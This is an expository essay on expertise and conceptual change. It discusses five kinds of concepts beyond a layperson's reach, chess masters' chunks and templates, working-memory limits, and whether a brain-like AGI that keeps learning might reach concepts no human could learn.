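# Expertise, scientific conceptual change, and whether a brain-like AGI would outgrow human concepts

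## Five ways a concept can be out of a layperson's reach

Nearly every adult knows what a cup, a friend and a debt are, but far fewer know what a compact group is or can see familiar patterns at a glance in a chess position. A five-minute explanation would not be enough to teach most other people either one, even though specialists have much the same brains as everyone else. Psychologists study this gap as expertise. Historians and philosophers of science study a related process, conceptual change, in which learning replaces or reorganizes a person's concepts instead of adding facts stated in the old ones. Some AI safety researchers also study the subject because they expect machines that will learn as people do and keep learning for much longer.

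*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) shows how wide the gap can be. The study scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing. Participants heard short statements, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant," and had four seconds to think before judging each one true, false or meaningless. On the mathematical statements, the mathematicians got 63% right and the others 37%, where guessing would give 33%. On general knowledge, such as what happened to debtors in ancient Greece, the groups scored 65% and 64%. The non-mathematicians did somewhat better than chance at telling meaningful mathematical statements from meaningless ones, but they could not tell which of the meaningful ones were true.

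### Concepts, and why two minds differ in them

No complete account of human concepts exists, and the philosopher Colin McGinn remarks in *Cognitive Closure Generalized* that the concept of a concept is hard to articulate. As a working definition, a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that a mind applies to many cases and reasons with. Someone who has the concept of a cup can recognize one in an unfamiliar shape, expect it to hold liquid, and see that a jam jar would do instead. Common sense here means the concepts that nearly every adult acquires without special training. (CSSLab's *Researchers examine the self-serving fiction of ‘objective’ political news* describes work by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, who apply the term to claims and measure both how far people agree on a claim and how far they know that they agree.) A world model is a learner's internal store of concepts and their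 relations, which the learner uses to predict and plan. A mathematician's world model includes everyday concepts, such as cups, as well as specialist ones, such as compact groups.

Common sense is less uniform than the definition suggests. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, with politicians in place of animals for half of them. The same person gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked twice, but two people picked at random agreed on only about half of the judgements. From how the answers clustered, they estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Participants also expected more agreement than there was. These differences are mild, though. Two people with slightly different concepts of a penguin can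 still talk about penguins easily, and either could probably learn the other's version in a minute or two, whereas nobody learns what a compact group is that quickly.

Two minds can end up with different concepts because they have different learning algorithms, because they have had different experiences, or because one of them has learned for longer. A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a brain in response to what happens to it. A dog can live in a rented flat for twelve years without acquiring the concept of rent, probably because of its learning algorithm rather than a lack of exposure. Experience explains much of the difference between a fisherman's concepts and a shepherd's. A first-year student's concepts differ from those of a professor who began with the same textbooks because the professor has learned for longer.

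Among people, a difference in learning algorithm looks like the least promising of these explanations. Amalric and Dehaene found that analysis, algebra, topology and geometry all activated the same network in mathematicians' brains, in frontal, parietal and lower temporal regions, and that this network largely spared the language areas. The same sites respond to numbers and formulas in people with no mathematical training. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) found a similar network in blind mathematicians, so it can develop without visual experience. This evidence is indirect, because brain scans locate activity but don't reveal the rule by which the brain learns. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari also said in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that nobody yet knows whether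 becoming an expert changes how a person does arithmetic, or whether arithmetic lays the foundation for the expertise. He would like to see someone teach advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and watch what changes. Even that would not separate experience from amount, because a person who studies mathematics for longer also encounters more of it.

### The five kinds

An *untrained* concept is one a person could learn only with years of study. The invariant measure from the experiment is an example. The rotations of a ball form a compact group, and a measure on that group assigns a size to each collection of rotations. The measure is left-invariant if that size stays the same when one extra rotation follows every rotation in the collection, and bi-invariant if the size also stays the same when the extra rotation comes before them. Every finite left-invariant measure on a compact group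 is bi-invariant. A reader who follows this explanation has the gist of one statement but would still have to guess at the next one on the list.

Some concepts are *unstated*, or what is usually called tacit knowledge. Their owner uses them accurately but cannot put them into words. A radiologist's hunch about a scan is one example. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes another, in which an experienced quantum physicist can often sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say how. Asking the expert does not help the layperson here, because the expert has no explanation to give.

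A concept is *unpictured* if people can state it and calculate with it but cannot form an image of it from everyday experience of objects in space and time. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Sliding a cube along a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, turns its 8 corners into 16, half at the start of the slide and half at the end. Its 12 edges become 24, and each of the 8 moving corners traces out another, which makes 32. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but probably no one can visualize a tesseract the way they visualize a cube. The quantum state of an electron is also unpictured. Concepts can be unpictured to different degrees, since specialists in relativity report a growing feel for curved space-time after years of working with it.

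A concept is *unsurveyed* when a competent person can follow each step, but the whole is too long for one person to take in. The standard example is a proof that runs to thousands of pages. The discovery of the Higgs boson is probably another, since Boudry and colleagues doubt that any single scientist understands every detail of it, though the physicists involved understand it collectively.

Last, a concept is *beyond capacity* if no human could learn it. Nobody can offer an uncontested example, because describing one in any detail would require some grasp of it. Philosophers usually rely on an analogy instead, such as a dog's inability to understand electrons.

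The same concept can be out of reach in more than one way, and for different people. A quantum state is untrained for a layperson and unpictured for everybody, including the physicists who use it daily. More importantly, a concept can be untrained, unstated, unpictured or unsurveyed while some human has it. A trained person has the concept an untrained one lacks, the radiologist spots the tumour, and the geometer gets the right number of edges. Perhaps nobody holds all of the long proof in mind at once, but each step is understood by somebody, and any mathematician can understand and use the final theorem. If a concept is beyond capacity, however, no human has it, and more teaching would not change that.

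### Is anything beyond human capacity?

McGinn thinks some concepts can be beyond the reach of a whole type of mind. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, quote his 1989 definition, under which a type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. They explain that the obstacle must lie in the knower, so the region beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because no creature located where humans are could observe it. The obstacle must also be complete and hold in principle, not merely for lack of time or money.

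The condition about time is too generous to people when we compare them with machines. A concept that took three hundred years to learn, even with the best teaching available, would be out of every person's reach, so it belongs with the concepts beyond capacity. But the time that counts is the time needed to learn a concept, not to discover it. Humanity took tens of thousands of years to arrive at curved space-time, and a physics student can now learn it in a few years.

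McGinn's main candidate is the link between brain and consciousness. He argues that this link has a perfectly natural explanation that human minds cannot reach. Vlerick and Boudry reply that he offers the wrong sort of evidence. He describes bewilderment, the head spinning in "theoretical disarray", which shows at most that people could not intuitively grasp the true theory. They might still have the theory, just as physicists have quantum mechanics, which makes extremely accurate predictions and still baffles the people who work with it. On this reading, McGinn has given reasons to expect a theory of consciousness to be unpictured, or something close to it, but no reason yet to think it beyond capacity. The reply seems right, although McGinn's conclusion could still be true on other grounds.

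Boudry and colleagues go further and doubt that a hard limit exists. They imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, whose brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time or wave functions. The report would have been wrong. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but people acquired writing, mathematics and instruments, and pooled what they knew. If human understanding does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be more like a swamp, where each step is harder than the last, than a wall.

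This is a good argument against declaring any particular problem hopeless, but a weaker argument that nothing is beyond capacity, because a history of the concepts people have reached leaves out any they could not reach. Pooling can let a community manage a theory that no single brain could, but the theory is then unsurveyed for each member. Boudry and colleagues accept that a time may come when nobody can understand some scientific theories. They also discuss an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that does not depend on evolution, which is that any finite thinking system has a structure that limits what it can think. If Fodor is right, a machine would have limits too, though they might differ from human ones.

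### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works on one possible version, called brain-like AGI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) explains that it would run on principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes counts an AGI as brain-like whether engineers copy those principles from neuroscience or discover them independently.

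The definition depends on a claim about people that Byrnes makes in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts out useless and becomes useful only through learning during the person's lifetime. He compares it to a neural network that starts with random settings, or to a blank flash drive. Genes still supply the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring between regions and settings such as how fast each region learns, and the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth, so he does not mean that the brain is a blank slate. On this view, a newborn's cortex contains neither "cup" nor "quantum state", and broadly the same procedure later produces both. Byrnes finds it plausible that a fairly simple procedure, one that exploits regularities such as things being made of other things, could eventually invent quantum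 mechanics, but he cannot see how a collection of special-purpose parts could, given how little quantum mechanics resembles anything in the ancestral environment.

A brain-like AGI would build its world model the same way. Nobody would write or label the entries, and the AGI would keep adding and revising them as it ran.

Many people reject the claim about the cortex, or would if asked. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution gave the mind specialized modules, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Others say that evolution "pretrained" the cortex, so that it does useful things from the start. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as being on his side, and says he is unsure how far his own view is from the mainstream.

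Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned children three times, a year apart, from the end of preschool through second grade. Sentences about arithmetic and geometry already activated an adult-like network at the first scan, and parts of that network grew more selective for mathematics over the next two years. The researchers argue that this counts against theories that a child needs long exposure to language before the brain handles mathematical and other sentences separately. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, who allows for innate wiring and whose learning algorithm would have had five years to work by the first scan. The result makes it likely that something inborn influences where in the brain mathematical concepts end up, but the scans cannot show whether anything inborn also limits which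 concepts a learner can reach.

If Byrnes is right about the cortex, an engineer could run roughly the same learning algorithm that people have for the equivalent of thousands of years. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that a machine's concepts of dogs and tables would stay close to human ones while its theoretical concepts drifted away, but that drift could mean several things. People already live with concepts that most of them have not trained for, and with others that even experts cannot state, picture or survey. A machine with many more of these would be hard to understand, but a person with enough time and help could still grasp any one of them. No amount of time or help would let a person grasp a concept beyond human capacity. The question is whether longer learning of the human kind would only add more concepts of the first four kinds or would eventually reach concepts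 that no human could learn.

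## How chess masters store patterns as chunks

Psychologists have measured the patterns that a chess master sees on the board far more closely than any other kind of untrained concept. Tournament players have numerical ratings, so researchers can compare their skill precisely, and they can make a meaningful position meaningless by shuffling the pieces. Psychologists usually call such a pattern a chunk, meaning a familiar pattern that a person keeps in long-term memory and handles as one item.

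### Five seconds at the board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weaker chess players choose a move. He found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, although the masters spent their time on better moves. Stronger players did better, however, when he showed them a position from an unfamiliar master game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that his grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after two to five seconds, while his weakest subject, a good amateur, barely managed 50%.

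Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner, showing them each board for five seconds. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had on the middle-game positions, and the master had no advantage. A generally better memory would have helped the master with the random boards too.

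Sixteen pieces was a low score compared with that of de Groot's grandmaster. The master complained that some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, he averaged 81%, against 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. He recognized four of those nine positions but did only slightly better on them (83%) than on the other five (79%), so he can't have been relying mainly on memory of particular games.

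To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying positions that stayed in view. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk at each glance. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces when they didn't look back at the position, but averaged about three seconds when they did. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause longer than two seconds in the memory test as a boundary between chunks.

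They then checked whether these boundaries matched the relations between pieces on the board. For each pair of pieces placed in succession, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pairs within a chunk tended to have several of these relations, while pairs separated by a long pause were much more like random pairs. The check was needed because the pauses might only have shown when a player was reaching for more pieces. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were of three familiar types: pawn chains, the defensive arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

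Chase and Simon expected everyone to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger. The master's first chunk in each middle-game position was larger (3.8 pieces on average, against the beginner's 2.4), but he also recalled more chunks (7.7 per position, against 5.3). In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson found a likely reason when they gave 12 players the test both with real pieces and on a computer. The masters' largest chunks averaged 7.5 pieces on the real board and 14.8 on the screen. A hand holds only four or five chess pieces, so players with a real set probably have to break a large chunk into several handfuls. On the screen, players at every level averaged fewer than three chunks, though novices recalled slightly fewer than the rest. This suggests that masters have much the same working memory (the small store of items a person can keep active and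 combine at one moment) as other people.

### How a program grows a stock of chunks

In the early 1960s Herbert Simon and Edward Feigenbaum wrote a program called EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which learns to recognize patterns by growing a network of tests. Two later programs, MAPP and CHREST, apply the method to chess. Their details make the claim that masters know a lot of patterns specific enough to test.

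Chess players name squares by column, a to h from White's left, and by row, 1 to 8 from White's side. Suppose CHREST is given a white king on g1 with white pawns on f2, g2 and h2. It starts at the top of its network and tests which piece is on which square. It follows the branch that matches the result to another such test, and continues until no test applies. The point it reaches, called a node, holds a stored pattern, which the program compares with the board. If the pattern is right but incomplete, perhaps because it lacks the pawn on h2, the program adds the missing piece. If the two conflict, perhaps because the pattern has a pawn on g3 where the board has one on g2, the program grows a branch from that node to a new one, so that it can tell the two arrangements apart in future.

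CHREST learns by moving a simulated eye over thousands of positions from master games, taking in the pieces within two squares of where it looks. *Memory for the Meaningless* (Gobet, 1998) gives the human processing times assumed in the program as 10 milliseconds for each test and eight seconds to create a new chunk. Recognition is therefore very fast and learning is slow, which roughly fits a master's quick grasp of a position and long training.

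Simon and Kevin Gilmartin built the computer program MAPP in 1973. It sorted groups of pieces through an EPAM network, kept a label for each chunk it recognized in a small short-term store, and used the labels to rebuild the board. It did better than a good amateur but worse than a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its scores to estimate that a grandmaster's performance would require between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later writers often give the figure as 50,000, which is about the number of words an educated English speaker knows.

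The estimate is looser than the single figure makes it sound. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, found that recall in a simplified version of CHREST closely followed the equation

percentage correct = a + b × log(number of chunks),

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in the stock of chunks adds the same number of percentage points, so a small error in measuring recall becomes a large error in the estimated stock. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, later picked the CHREST networks that came closest to the recall of four groups of human players:

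| Players | Pieces recalled from game positions | Chunks in the closest network |
|---|---|---|
| Weak club players | 40% | 1,010 |
| Moderate to strong club players | 55% | 3,008 |
| Masters and near-masters | 61% | 15,003 |
| Grandmasters | 84% | 300,009 |

The grandmasters' network has three times as many chunks as the top of Simon and Gilmartin's range. If CHREST is about right, a safer estimate is that a grandmaster has tens or hundreds of thousands of chunks.

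The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the true number might be as low as 2,500. He pointed out that one chunk could cover many patterns if it recorded how the pieces relate to one another but not their colour or exact squares. Gobet and Simon tested this idea with mirror images. Reflecting a position from left to right preserves every attack and defence but moves every piece to a different square, so a player who stored only relations should recall the reflected board just as well. Players recalled it less well, and the program's recall also fell, from 65% to 53%. This is strong evidence against Holding's figure, although it doesn't establish any particular larger one.

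### Random boards and interruptions

Chess masters recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks long reported that they have no advantage. While Gobet and Simon were developing their model CHREST, its recall of random boards improved slightly as its network grew, and they worried that something was wrong with the model. They then found 13 published experiments that had used random boards. Masters had a small advantage in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's famous study, in which the master did worse than the beginner. In Gobet's summary of data from 20 players, masters recalled 23.7% of a random board and good amateurs recalled 11.7%.

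One explanation, suggested by the program, is that when someone scatters 25 pieces at random, two or three will sometimes form a familiar pattern by accident, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of these accidents. Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang instead proposed that masters exploit regularities that survive the shuffling, such as each side having one king. Gobet and Waters therefore chose the pieces at random as well as the squares, so a board might have three black knights and the wrong number of kings. Across 36 players, the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster was still about 1.25 pieces, close to CHREST's prediction of 1.5. The random-board results led to a correction of the textbooks but supported the idea of chunks.

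Experiments with interruptions posed a problem for Chase and Simon's theory. The theory says that five seconds is too short to create a new chunk in long-term memory, so a player who has seen a board for that long holds only a few labels in working memory. Any task that occupies working memory should then make the player forget the position. In 1976, Neil Charness tested this by filling a 30-second delay before recall with various tasks. Recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position caused no significant loss. In later experiments, players saw up to five boards in a row for five seconds each, and the more boards they saw, the more pieces they recalled in total.

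Gobet and Simon's answer was template theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. Like other chunks, templates take years to build up, but a player can fill their slots within seconds. CHREST turns a chunk into a template when the chunk contains at least five elements and more than three of the nodes below it vary in the same respect, such as which piece stands on a certain square. The program then opens a slot for that square, and filling a slot takes a quarter of a second instead of eight seconds.

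Information in a template's slots is stored in long-term memory, so it can survive a task that occupies working memory, provided the player retains the template's label or has time to learn another way to retrieve it. A player who sees five boards needs roughly one template for each. Random boards almost never match a template, so masters can use only the small chunks that occur by chance, which explains why their advantage there is slight. Templates also fit the speed of recall reported in Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, where masters recalled about as much after one second as players one class below them did after ten.

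### One position in two memories

Part of one position from that study contains 18 pieces. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, bishops on e3 and f1, a knight on c3, and pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2. Black has a bishop on g7, knights on c5 and d7, and pawns on b7, c6, d6, f7 and g6.

A beginner might store the white pawns on g2 and h2 as one pair, the black pawn on g6 and the bishop behind it as another, and the white king on its own. These three items contain five pieces in total and take up most or all of the beginner's working memory.

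CHREST, with a network of 300,000 chunks, stored all 18 pieces in a single template. Thirteen belong to the core: White's five pawns, bishop on e3 and knight on c3, and Black's pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6, bishop on g7 and knight on c5. The other five fill slots, which takes about 1.25 seconds at the program's rate. If a master does something similar, the position takes up one item of working memory and leaves room for more, including the black king, which this template doesn't cover.

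According to template theory, the master's template would also help with choosing what to do next, because it is linked to the opening the position came from and to the plans and moves that usually suit it, whereas a beginner's pair of pawns has no such links. The program has learned only patterns and sequences of moves, so these simulations haven't tested the theory's claim about links to plans.

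### Rival accounts

Gobet co-invented template theory and has published many of the comparisons between theories of chess memory, so each argument needs checking separately.

Holding's own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), starts from the fact that chess players win by finding good moves, not by memorizing boards. He argued that masters search more and better than weaker players, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more. In his view, they remember a position as a variation on a familiar theme and memorize very little by rote. He also thought that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to suggest good moves, and that recognizing the position on the board would not help a player think several moves ahead.

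His best evidence was an experiment he ran with Robert Reynolds using random positions. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones, yet they were better at finding the best move. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, reply that players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine while looking ahead, so a memory test on the starting position misses most of the recognition. This is a fair reading of the original theory, which included imagined positions. But a random board still looks mostly random two or three moves later, and the reply would be stronger with evidence that familiar patterns appear that soon. A separate weakness of SEEK is that Holding described it only in words, without enough detail for anyone to build a working model of its memory component.

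Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed the theory of long-term working memory in 1995, drawing on studies of people who trained themselves to memorize up to 100 digits read aloud at one per second. These people had prepared a retrieval structure, a set of cues in long-term memory to which they could quickly attach new material. Roman orators did something similar when they attached the parts of a speech to places along an imagined route. Ericsson and Kintsch suggested that a chess expert has a mental board of 64 squares that works the same way. The theory easily explains why interruptions do so little harm.

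Ericsson and Kintsch's theory has more trouble explaining memory for random boards. If a master can attach any piece to any square, a random board should be nearly as easy to recall as a real one, but masters recall less than a quarter of it. Gobet adds that storing 32 pieces in five seconds would mean storing each one in about 0.16 seconds, while the other memory experts in these studies needed at least a second per item. Ericsson and Kintsch could say that masters attach whole patterns instead of single pieces, but then pattern recognition would explain most of the recall. Template theory keeps their idea of fast storage in long-term memory but limits it to positions that are already partly familiar to the player.

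Ericsson's own later work supports the basic idea of a chunk. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) ignored pauses and counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two successive attempts. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. On game positions, the two groups' chunks differed on nearly every measure, and among the rated players, the size of the largest chunk increased with skill.

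Alexandre Linhares accepts that experts have chunks but disagrees about what the chunks contain. *Understanding Our Understanding of Strategic Scenarios* (Linhares and Brum, 2007) found that players see very different positions as strongly similar when the pieces keep the same abstract roles, such as attacking or guarding something. On this view, experts store the pieces' roles, and the exact squares they occupy matter much less. Critics replied that the players matched positions by role because the instructions told them to. Linhares and Brum answered that only the experts could follow those instructions.

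Linhares and Freitas (2010) went further, arguing that experts regard a position as essentially the same after every piece has shifted by a square or two. Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*, showed that shifting one of Linhares and Freitas's own examples turns a win into a draw. Another example ends in a smothered mate: White sacrifices the queen next to the black king, a black rook has to capture it, and a white knight then gives checkmate because Black's own pieces and the edges of the board leave the king nowhere to go. The mate no longer works if the position is shifted away from the corner. Lane and Gobet concede that smaller patterns can move. A white pawn on d4 can capture a knight on e5, and a pawn on e4 can capture one on f5 in the same way, but a program that records exact squares has no natural way to treat these as one idea.

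Each side's preferred experiment tends to favour the kind of memory it proposes. In a recall test, a piece counts as correct only if it is on the right square, so players who remember exact locations do well, whereas judging whether two positions are similar leads players to think about the pieces' roles. Masters probably have both kinds of memory. Gobet and Simon themselves mention the possibility that players store both specific and abstract patterns and recognize the specific ones faster.

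### Is a chunk a concept?

The castled-king pattern is reusable, as a concept has to be, since it appears in a large share of games. But the concept of a cup is also flexible enough to include a jam jar used for drinking, and a chunk that records exact squares has very little of this flexibility. A player with only the chunk for a white king on g1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2 would need another chunk for the same arrangement on Black's side. Such a chunk is better described as a memory unit than as a concept.

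A template is much closer to a concept. It covers a whole family of positions, with slots for the ways they differ and links to moves and plans that the player can reason with. "Smothered mate" is clearly a concept, because a player who knows it can look for the pattern in a new position, try to bring it about, and explain why it fails in the middle of the board. Knowing thousands of exact patterns probably helps a player notice when such a concept applies.

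Masters can easily explain concepts that have names, and chess books are full of such explanations. But when de Groot and Gobet asked masters to describe what they had seen, the masters talked about openings and plans and almost never mentioned chunks, such as small clusters of pieces that defend one another. Gobet and Simon report two suggested reasons: the clusters are so obvious to masters that they don't notice them, and many of the clusters have no name.

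Yet a single chunk is easy to teach once someone has written it down. The castled king with its three pawns takes one sentence to describe, and a beginner could memorize it in well under a minute. At CHREST's rate of eight seconds per chunk, learning 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours, and even 300,000 would take less than 700 hours. Chase and Simon's theory, however, is that it takes ten years or more. Some of the difference must come from forgetting, and some from games in which the player meets no new patterns. Gobet points to the rest of what a master has to learn, including templates, the moves and plans that suit them, and the links between them. A complete list of a master's chunks would therefore give a beginner only the part of the master's knowledge that is quickest to learn.

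## How much a mind can hold at once, and whether that limits its concepts

Chess masters seem to hold about as many items in working memory as beginners, but each of their items contains more. If the same is true of other experts, people have built all their concepts from a few items at a time. Even experts might be unable to grasp a concept that required holding many more items at once. Whether any such concept exists depends on how small working memory is and how well people can work around that limit.

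### From seven items to about four

The best-known estimate of how much a mind can hold at once is seven items. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller described three kinds of experiment that all gave a number close to seven. People who heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was could keep about six tones apart. They could count up to five or six dots without error when the dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and they could repeat back a spoken list of about seven items. Miller thought it a mistake to treat these results as one limit, and suspected that all the sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence."

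His reason depends on how much information each item carries, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing among eight takes three bits. People's judgments of tones level off at about 2.5 bits, however many tones the experimenter uses. If memory for lists had the same sort of limit, people would remember fewer items when each item carried more information. People can remember about seven decimal digits, which carry about 23 bits in total. If 23 bits were the limit, they would remember only two or three words from a list of a thousand, at about 10 bits per word, and 23 binary digits, at one bit each. They actually remember about five words and nine binary digits. Memory for lists is therefore limited mainly by the number of items, which Miller called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

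Seven is probably too high an estimate of working memory alone, because people can also rehearse or group items. Someone who hears eight digits might silently recite five of them while attending to the other three, or might merge some of the digits into pairs. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that make these strategies difficult. In some, participants kept repeating one word while the list was playing. In others, they saw a large array too briefly to rehearse or group its contents. People then remembered about four chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. Cowan explains this by proposing that a person can attend to only about four chunks at a time.

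Psychologists still disagree about what the number measures, and some doubt that there is a fixed number. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each list. People made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer concludes that the limit applies to temporary links between things, not to the things themselves. If so, the limit bears directly on concepts, because understanding a concept largely means knowing how its parts are linked.

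### Regrouping binary digits

Miller showed how chunking gets around the limit with a string of 18 binary digits, which is more than any participant could recall after hearing it once. Someone who learns a number for each possible pair or triple of digits has far fewer items to remember:

| Grouping | What the person remembers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101000100111001110 | 18 |
| Pairs | 220213032 | 9 |
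| Triples | 504716 | 6 |

In the last row, 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1, and so on up to 111, which becomes 7. These are octal, or base-eight, digits. The person remembers 504716 and translates it back at the end, first turning 5 into 101.

Sidney Smith tested whether 20 people could remember more binary digits by recoding them in groups. They could normally repeat nine binary digits or seven octal ones. Seven octal digits encode 21 binary digits, but after studying a recoding scheme for five or ten minutes, people improved less than expected from this conversion. Miller thought the translation had to be almost automatic, because otherwise a person loses the next group while working on the last one. Smith then drilled himself for much longer. He could repeat 12 octal digits, and by recoding he reached 24 binary digits with pairs, 36 with triples and about 40 with groups of four or five. The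 gain levelled off there, probably because he gave the larger groups ordinary decimal numbers, many of which have two digits.

Smith's trick does not compress anything in the technical sense, though many researchers describe chunking as compression. Eighteen random binary digits carry 18 bits of information, and so do the six octal digits that replace them. The regrouping helps only because people can remember an octal digit almost as easily as a binary one.

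True compression needs a pattern that the person already knows. Cowan uses the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which an American may recognize as FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Twelve random letters carry about 56 bits. If someone knows a thousand such abbreviations and expects to hear four of them, the same string carries only about 40 bits, because that knowledge rules out most other strings. Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman made this idea more precise in 2012 by defining a chunk as one unit in the shortest available description of a sequence. When they varied the regularity of digit sequences, they found that people could recall about three or four chunks, equivalent to about seven digits in a typical list. On this account, Miller's seven items and Cowan's four chunks are measures of much the same capacity, before and after compression.

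### Seventy-nine digits

Ordinary practice at repeating digits helps a little. In 1929, two adults who took more than 50 tests over four months increased the number of digits they could repeat by about 40%. Anders Ericsson and William Chase got a far larger effect in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), where one person went from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

This person, known as SF, was a long-distance runner who turned groups of digits into running times. He might remember 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. But 79 digits make about 20 groups, which is still far too many to hold at once. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, describe a hierarchical system for retrieving them. SF collected his groups into larger groups, so he had only a few things to keep in order at any one level.

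When the researchers switched from digits to letters, SF's span fell back to about six. If his working memory had grown, he should have done better with letters too. He had instead gained a stock of meaningful digit groups and a system for finding them again. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average spans learned the method and reached 80 to 90 digits, so it doesn't depend on unusual talent. Chase and Ericsson point to similar feats in other fields. Expert telegraphers, for example, could fall 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message and still get it right.

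A list of 79 digits isn't a concept, though. Reasoning usually requires considering how items affect one another, and SF could recite his running times without doing so.

### How many variables a person can relate

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that the limit on reasoning is the number of variables a person can relate in a single step. "Bigger than" relates two variables. The formula speed = distance/time relates three. A proportion, such as a/b = c/d, relates four, because whether it holds depends on all four numbers.

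Halford and colleagues give the example of a puzzle. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is annoyingly hard, even though everyone knows the days of the week, because it is difficult to find a part that makes sense on its own. It becomes easy once someone breaks it into steps. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. They call this segmentation. The other way to reduce the load is to pack several variables into one chunk.

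If neither method is available, they put the limit for adults at about four variables and describe it as a soft limit. Halford tested it with Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading the kind of data involved. They looked at bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics and chose the words that correctly completed a description.

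Each graph showed an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depended on another. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate might depend on whether the cakes had icing. Interactions suit this purpose because a description that ignores one of the variables will be wrong. The researchers also compared two three-way problems with one four-way problem, with about the same amount of text and number of bars, so a worse result on the four-way problem could not be due to having more to read.

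Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes comments they made after the harder problems, such as "I kept losing information."

A later experiment with an interaction task, in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, shows how accuracy changed with complexity. Its 86 participants gave two answers at each level, after one of two warm-up exercises. Pooling the two groups gives these results:

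| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two separate relations between two variables | 92% |
| One relation between three variables | 84% |
| Two separate relations between three variables | 84% |
| One relation between four variables | 72% |

People did better with two smaller relations than with one larger one, which supports Halford's claim that the difficulty comes from relating variables and not just from the amount of material.

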